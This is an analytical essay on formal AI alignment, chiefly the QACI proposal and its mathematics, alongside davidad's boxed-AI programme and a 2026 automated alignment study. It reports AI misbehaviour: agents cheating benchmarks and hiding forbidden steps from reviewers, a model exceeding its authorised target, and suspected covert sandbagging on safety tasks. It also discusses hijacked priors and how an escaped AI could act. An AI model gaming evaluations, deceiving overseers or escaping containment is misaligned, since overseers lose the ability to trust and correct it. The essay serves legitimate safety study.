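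The pace could now change, because AI systems can do serious mathematics. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks theoretical alignment research may be unusually easy to automate, since models can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and verify proofs. Leake's plan would benefit less than most because its bottleneck is choosing the right definitions, and a proof checker can't be used to test whether a definition of "aligned" captures what we mean by the word.

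Estimates for an actual formal programme give some idea of how uncertain such timetables are. In 2022 the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, said his programme would take five to ten years, while Connor Leahy, another researcher, said it would take thirty to sixty. Dalrymple recalled the disagreement in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Alignment with Awakening* (July 2026). By then he thought it was "kind of too late" for the programme to prevent dangerous superintelligence.

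Unlike Leake, Dalrymple proposed keeping a powerful AI in an engineered container, as one would uranium, and letting out only products, such as software, that came with a proof that they met their specification. The British research agency ARIA put £59 million into this work, which continues under Nora Ammann. According to The Cognitive Revolution, it is on course to produce usable tools by the end of 2027, within Dalrymple's original estimate. He gave up on the strategy because it needed every developer with enough computing power to adopt safe methods, and he thinks China's effort to make its own advanced chips has ended any prospect of that. A formal method can therefore be ready on time and still fail because too few developers use it. Leake's plan avoids this problem because a singleton does not need its rivals to adopt anything, but it has to be built before rivals build their own.

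### What trained models had become by 2026

By 2026 researchers knew much more about how trained models respond to attempts to align them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, in small open models. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip.

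The score rewarded improvement across the board. On each test it measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new model had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 had closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero. Closing 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third therefore scored zero, although the ordinary average would be 60%.

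For all ten faults, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly worked when another AI probed the models in conversation. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after a trial, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But if Leake's estimate of 50 years applied to faults like these, it now looks far too long.

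However, people already knew how to measure these faults. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out work that humans find hard to judge, such as supervising systems more capable than humans. When the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not generalise. In 2.4% of 1,601 runs the agents cheated, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance, or by hiding a forbidden step from the reviewer. Monitors caught those cases, but nobody knows how many others they missed.

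OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra illustrates the same limit. The model's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a test of whether an AI facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Yet OpenAI conceded in its documentation that it probably could not catch Astra covertly doing poor work. Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that this was happening on safety tasks the model disliked. OpenAI could measure Astra's large improvement on one behaviour but could not rule out a less visible one. A developer in that position can't tell whether good scores reflect good goals, which is the difficulty Leake expected with trained models.

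Even so, many researchers have become more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. He thinks models learn to understand human values from their training text, and that developers can fail many times and learn from it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agrees that safeguards can evolve along with the models, but says the field is still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet.

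Irving expects a "phase shift" once models are more capable than the people supervising them, and all the existing evidence comes from before that point. He worked on Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot that had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems, so its good behaviour had not carried over to the new kind of task. Irving proposes slowing AI down and pursuing a broad set of theoretical and experimental projects, including agent foundations. He shares much of Leake's distrust of generalisation but does not conclude that one method should replace the rest.

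Dalrymple has moved furthest in the other direction. He put the chance of AI catastrophe at seventy-something per cent in 2022 and below 5% in July 2026. In *Dialogue*, a January 2026 exchange with Gabriel Alfour, he said that the most efficient way for an AI to gain strategic ability involves learning basically all human concepts and making them more coherent, which makes alignment "much much easier" than he had thought. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* gives his view that some models are, more likely than not, already aligned enough to stay aligned as they improve themselves. If he is right, the target is wider than Leake thought, and some models are already within it.

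Dalrymple's evidence is mostly his own conversations with successive models, and he admits that he can't transfer it to anyone else. The interview's introduction, which the host had an AI model write, includes the fair objection that a model that had grasped something real about goodness would give the same answers as one that mirrored what wise-sounding people approve of. Dalrymple's change of mind is better evidence about the prospects of his formal programme than about the safety of trained models.

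Some mathematicians are trying to get stronger guarantees without giving up trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train it until the estimate is acceptably small. Running the model and counting failures would not be enough, because a million trials have only about a one in a thousand chance of revealing a failure that happens once in a billion uses. The centre is therefore looking for ways to calculate such rates from a network's structure. Its methods often estimate various quantities far better than sampling does, but so far only for random networks. Leake's essay left room for such work by allowing that machine learning might turn out to suit an aligned AI very well. Somebody would still have to define "catastrophe", but that is a much smaller job than defining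 a good world.

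## QACI, the formal goal that followed

Leake first described QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", in autumn 2022, shortly after the October essay. QACI defines a good action through the judgement of a particular person who has had a very long time to think.

The idea grew out of Kosoy's proposal PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". As Leake later explained it in a dialogue between characters from the anime *Evangelion*, a PreDCA machine would search its model of the universe for the agent that did most to bring the machine into existence. It would check that this "precursor" was the intended human user, work out the user's utility function and maximise it. Leake worried that the search might pick out a nearby fly or the process of evolution instead.

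As in PreDCA, the machine in QACI finds its user within a mathematical description of everything that exists, and it serves the user as they were before it started running. But it looks for a computer file instead of an agent, because a file is a string of bits, which mathematics can specify exactly.

### One day, many times over

The procedure begins when the AI's code generates a large file of random text and sends it to a person at a computer. The code then does nothing until the person replies, after thinking about the file for a day (a week, in the dialogue). The rest of the AI then starts running, with a goal that depends on what the person would have answered if the file had contained something else.

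The real file is gibberish, so the real answer hardly matters. But suppose the file had begun with "return a good scoring of actions", an opening question that Leake later suggested. In plain text that is 32 characters, or 256 bits, and a random file would begin that way about once in 10⁷⁷ tries. So anyone who opened such a file would know that they were in the imagined version of the day, and could start working on an answer.

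A day is too short to decide what a superintelligence should do, so the person can end it by writing notes, which become the question in another imagined run of the same day. The chain stops when an answer opens with an agreed phrase, such as "okay, i'm done for sure", followed by formal mathematics. A chain of 3,650 runs contains ten years of thought, although the real person spent only one day and the imagined person in each run knows about earlier runs only from the notes. The notes can include software for use in later runs. An answer can also contain a calculation of any length, and the definition treats the result as known.

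Chains can also branch, so fifty might start from different hints and one more could compare the results. Branching protects against accidents, such as a truck hitting the person on one of the imagined days. If a link fails 5% of the time, three copies that fail independently will all fail once in 8,000 cases. Branching helps less with errors of judgement, because all the copies share the person's blind spots. Leake's first description suggested sending questions to several people who could work together, which would help with such errors.

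Leake thinks of QACI as a way to implement "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what we would want if we knew more and had thought for longer. One worry is that QACI locks in somebody's values as they stood on a single day. Leake replies that a reasonable person wouldn't answer with their current tastes. They would ask for a world in which people can keep reflecting on their values, while permanently ruling out a few changes, such as coming to want everyone to suffer. That works if the person at the computer is reasonable, which the mathematics cannot guarantee.

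The arrangement should also stop the AI from manipulating its user. An AI that asks people what to do has a motive to influence the reply, by flattering them or by hacking the interface. In QACI, the person replied before the goal-seeking part of the AI ran. The AI doesn't write the questions either, since the first is fixed and the person writes the rest. What the person would have answered is then a mathematical fact, which the AI can guess but cannot change. This protects the person only from the AI they are launching, and protecting them from other AIs is harder.

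### The mathematics

In 2023, Leake and Julia Persson, a colleague at Orthogonal, published a formalisation of QACI that they believed had most of the critical details in place. The formalisation has to define "what the person would have answered" without using concepts such as "person", "computer" or "Earth".

QACI starts from all possible universes. Each hypothesis α is a starting tape for a universal quantum computer that describes how a universe begins and what laws it follows. A hypothesis whose tape reads as the binary number *n* gets a weight proportional to 1/(*n* + 1)². A tape that is one bit longer encodes a number about twice as large and gets about a quarter of the weight, so simple universes count the most.

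The same rule gives less weight to later moments in a universe, with *n* now the number of steps since the beginning. Leake preferred this to halving the weight at every step because our world presumably comes after an enormous number of steps. By step 1,000, the squared rule leaves roughly a millionth of the original weight, while halving leaves about one part in 10³⁰¹. A commenter thought the choice of a square was arbitrary, which Leake had more or less admitted in the dialogue, where a character says that "at some point you just have to pick something".

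The next step is to find the question file. Leake calls a string of bits stored somewhere in a world a "blob", and locating one takes two programs. The first, *f*, splits a complete state of the world ω into the blob *b* and everything else, τ. The second, *g*, puts the world back together with a different blob *b*′ of the same length:

*f*(ω) = (*b*, τ)

*g*(*b*′, τ) = ω′

For example, suppose the whole world is the eight bits 11100101, and the file is the middle four, 1001. Then *f* returns 1001 and the two bits on each side. Given 0110 instead, *g* returns the altered world 11011001. When applied to that world, *f* must return 0110 as the file.

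Many pairs of programs pass this test. Slightly simplified, the weight of each is

*W* = *K*(*f*, *g*) × δ(ω) × the average over *b*′ of *S*(ω, ω′) / *T*(*b*′).

- *K*(*f*, *g*) is the simplicity of the two programs taken together, and falls by about a factor of four for each extra bit it takes to write them.
- δ(ω) is the weight of ω among the moments under search, such as those that come after some earlier event.
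- *S*(ω, ω′) measures how much of their past the real and altered worlds share.
- *T*(*b*′) is the number of steps *g* needs to build the altered world, plus the number *f* needs to read it.

The file is long and random because *f* could otherwise contain a copy of it. Storing gigabytes of noise in a program adds greatly to its complexity under *K*, so the simplest programs are those that read the file from the world. *S* penalizes a *g* that swaps the file but also rearranges the rest of history. Only the moments with the highest δ count among those at which a given *f* and *g* work. These should be the earliest, before anyone has had time to plant a forgery.

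Two more blobs, called observations, narrow the search further. The AI's makers would create one before the question and the other between the question and the launch. Leake and Persson would fill them with things like a copy of Wikipedia, a language model, the AI's code and an explanation of QACI.

Answers need extra help, because a short one like "yes" turns up all over the universe. The person's computer therefore adds a signature:

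Sign(π, *q*′) = *H*(π ‖ *q*′) ‖ π

Here π is the answer, *q*′ is the question it responds to, and ‖ joins two strings. *H* is a hash function, which turns any string into a random-looking one of fixed length, in this case 2³¹ bits (about 270 megabytes). Computing it has to be feasible for people but not for the AI, perhaps because it requires a quantum computer that the AI doesn't have. A signature makes an answer hard to mistake for stray data, but the formula contains no secret key, so the signature doesn't prove who wrote the answer. A hostile AI that later acquired a quantum computer could forge signed answers. The main defence against this is the preference for early moments.

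The final answer defines a function *u* that gives every possible action *a* a score between 0 and 1. If the scores are averaged, the AI's goal is to find the action with the highest value of

Score(*a*) = Σ *w*(*h*) · *p*(*u* | *h*) · *u*(*a*), summed over all *h* and *u*.

Each hypothesis *h* consists of a universe and the locations of the question and the observations within it, and *w*(*h*) is its weight. The term *p*(*u* | *h*) is the share of the answers found under *h* that define the function *u*. These shares add up to 1 for each *h*, so having answers that are hard to find does not reduce a hypothesis's influence.

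### When the search finds the wrong place

Leake distinguishes "naive" mislocations, where the search lands on something meaningless, from "adversarial" ones, where another intelligence has arranged what the search finds. An example with invented numbers shows why adversarial mislocations are worse. The AI has two possible actions, and someone's simulation has 40% of the weight.

| | Weight | Score for A | Score for B |
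|---|---|---|---|
| True location | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Hijacked simulation | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.58** | **0.70** |

The AI chooses B, although the real person prefers A and the true location has most of the weight. If the remaining 40% had gone to junk that gave both actions 0.5 on average, A would have won by 0.74 to 0.50. Leake's hope that the signal from correct locations would beat the noise depended on the junk averaging out this way.

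With these scores the hijackers need about 31% of the weight. If the person had a milder preference and gave B 0.85 instead of 0.5, just over 5% would be enough. An average favours whoever gives the most extreme scores, so an adversary has every reason to give them.

Leake and Persson weren't sure about averaging either. Their alternative is "Rose", a bargaining rule by a researcher known as Diffractor, which is meant to make threats between scoring functions harder. Leake also considered giving each function a limited budget of votes. Such rules could limit a minority's influence, but they offer little protection if the adversary has most of the weight.

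Paul Christiano has argued that simplicity priors are "malign". A civilisation that evolves in a very simple universe might want to influence other universes. It could simulate worlds where someone is about to use a simplicity prior to make a momentous decision. Each simulation would match the real world up to the decision, and afterwards the civilisation would make whatever it likes happen. A hypothesis that describes our situation directly has to pick out one computer from all the matter in our universe. The simulation hypothesis has to include the civilisation's physics, but it may need fewer bits to locate the decision-maker, because such a civilisation would simulate mainly decision-makers. When each bit changes a hypothesis's weight by a factor of four, a five-bit advantage means odds of about a thousand to one. The 60–40 split in the table corresponds to less than a third of a bit.

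Sceptics reply that the story assumes a lot. The simple universe must produce intelligent life that cares about universes it can never visit and has computing power to spare for them. They add that a learner would become less confident in the hypothesis each time the predicted interference failed to happen. This second objection doesn't help QACI much, because its AI makes a single decision and learns nothing from what happens next.

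Leake hoped that the person in the chain would come up with a decision theory that made such threats harmless. But an AI needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and it gets those beliefs from the prior. Leake's early outline of the mathematics, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, already acknowledged that hostile programs might control most of the weight before the person's decision theory came into play. The later dialogue leaves another version of the problem open. If quantum mechanics produces many branching worlds, alien AIs might forge any blob by trying every possible string across the branches.

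### Guessing instead of simulating

The definition of Score runs from the start of the universe to the present, and nobody could compute it. A critic on LessWrong argued that no computer inside the universe ever could, however intelligent, because tiny uncertainties grow too fast in chaotic systems. For example, the critic thought no machine would ever work out the air temperature, to five decimal places, at some spot above the ocean when the apple touched Newton's head.

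Leake first replied that a future computer might be large enough to rerun the past, but the critic rejected this. Leake's second reply was that the AI only has to make good guesses. For example, Leake didn't know what a neighbour had been thinking about at noon the day before, but could say it was more likely something French than something Korean. An AI could refine such guesses indefinitely and choose the action with the best expected score. The critic accepted that this saved the formalism.

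It does save the definition, but it is less clear how good the guesses would be. Predicting ten years of philosophical work is much harder than predicting a neighbour's idle thoughts, and an early mistake would affect all the later notes. The dialogue suggests that the AI could ask people for help, but also requires a sealed box that lets out only the AI's final action.

### The AI that would pursue it

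The AI is boxed because it would aim to find a high-scoring answer and give no weight to our world. If it escaped, it might kill everyone to get more computing power for the search. It is also "one-shot", meaning that it returns a single action, such as a Linux command that builds and launches a better AI, and then halts.

One commenter thought this asked too much of the first AI. Before it could design a trustworthy successor, it would have to solve several of the hardest problems in alignment, such as how a mind can keep its goals while rewriting itself. The commenter would rather have a "friendly superhero" of modest superintelligence, which might find it easier to end the danger directly with biotechnology or computer hacking and leave the hard theory for later. QACI allows for this, since the AI will favour direct action if the person's scoring function does. But either way the AI has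 to succeed with a single output and no feedback, so it would have to be extremely capable to be any use.

Another reader asked whether the AI had to maximise anything or could settle for saving the world with decent probability. The person could probably arrange this by giving every acceptable action the same score.

Nobody has an AI that takes such a goal, and the formalisation assumes one exists. Leake asked people with ideas for building it to get in touch privately, because Leake expected everyone to die soon after somebody published a working method. On this view, the lack of a published method is little evidence that the problem is hard, because if one had been published, we would not be alive to read it. A commenter replied that how AI systems work easily explains their history, without supposing that we are the lucky survivors.

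AI models have since solved open problems in mathematics, so a machine that does its best on a mathematical question is closer than it was in 2023. But while people can check a proof, nobody can calculate the true Score of even one action, so there is no way to train an AI on it or test the AI's guesses.

### What became of QACI

Few people examined the mathematics closely, which weakens one of the main arguments for a formal goal, that people can inspect it before launch. One reader complained that the formalisation was "light on explaining what it's even trying to do", couldn't see why it used cryptographic signing and asked what the letters QACI stood for. Another made a deck of flashcards, which someone reportedly found easier to follow than the post. Leake had never done mathematics seriously before QACI and took it on because "barely anyone else will".

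The project stayed small. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* names only Leake and Persson as working on QACI. It lists $55,000 in publicly announced funding for 2023–24, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and one output for 2024, "Epistemic states as a potential benign prior". The latter title suggests that Leake was still looking for a prior that adversaries could not capture. The reviewers found no published critiques of QACI, probably more because it received little attention than because it had no faults.

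Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers the year to 30 November 2025. Neither QACI nor Orthogonal appears in its theory section or in its lists of inactive projects and of groups that published nothing that year. The review still lists Kosoy's research programme, from which PreDCA came, with an estimated three full-time researchers and six outputs. In 2023 Leake predicted that the programme's main contribution to saving the world would be inspiring QACI.

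There appears to be no public work on QACI from 2025 or 2026. Leake and Persson may have stopped working on it, but the lack of publications doesn't prove that. Arb Research warns readers not to infer much from an omission, and Orthogonal had planned from the start to share its research through unlisted posts.
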